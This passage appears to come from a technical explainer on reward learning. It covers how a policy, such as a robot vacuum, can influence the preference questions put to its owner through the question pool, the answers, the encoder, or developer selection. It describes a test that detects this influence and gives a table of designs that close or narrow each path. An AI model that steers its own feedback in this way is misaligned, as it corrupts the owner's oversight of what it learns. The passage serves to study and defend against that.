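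A difference beyond the baseline shows that some path of influence is open. Matching results are much weaker evidence that no path is open, because the two policies may behave alike in the ways that affect the questions. Comparing two quiet policies, for example, would not reveal what the vacuum does. The second policy should therefore differ as much as possible from the first, and an engineer could even train it to change the questions.

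To find the path, the engineer can swap one thing at a time: the clips in the pool, the behavior around the owner during questions, or the encoder. In the example with speed and noise, swapping only the encoder would replace a question about noise with one about speed.

The test measures how much the questions depend on the policy. Finding out whether that dependence helps the owner requires an independent measure of what the owner wants, so a failed test doesn't mean that anything is wrong. Hu and colleagues' method would fail by design, and it trains better policies than its competitors.

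### Which design closes which path

The table covers the four paths by which a policy can affect the questions. "Closed" means the policy has no influence through that path, "narrowed" means some influence remains or the protection needs a further assumption, and "open" means the design does nothing to limit the influence. The column for answers includes their effect on the posterior, and the last column covers choices developers make after seeing how earlier policies performed.

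Direct and counterfactual learning only narrow the path through the answers, even with a perfect model of the owner, because the robot can still affect how much each answer reveals. The entries for REGIME and ReQueST assume that people give all their answers before the final policy trains and nobody retrains ReQueST's simulator on the agent's experience. Combining rows can close all four paths, but people would then never judge the mistakes that the policy itself discovers.

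| Design | Pool | Answers | Encoder | Selection across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed acquisition function only | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Share of questions reserved for a fixed source | Narrowed | Open | Open | Open |
| Decoupled approval | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open |
| Direct reward learning | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open |
| Counterfactual reward learning | Open | Narrowed | Open | Open |
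| Separate networks, or a stopped policy gradient | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open |
| Frozen encoder | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| REGIME, or ReQueST with a frozen simulator | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| All settings fixed before any policy trains | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
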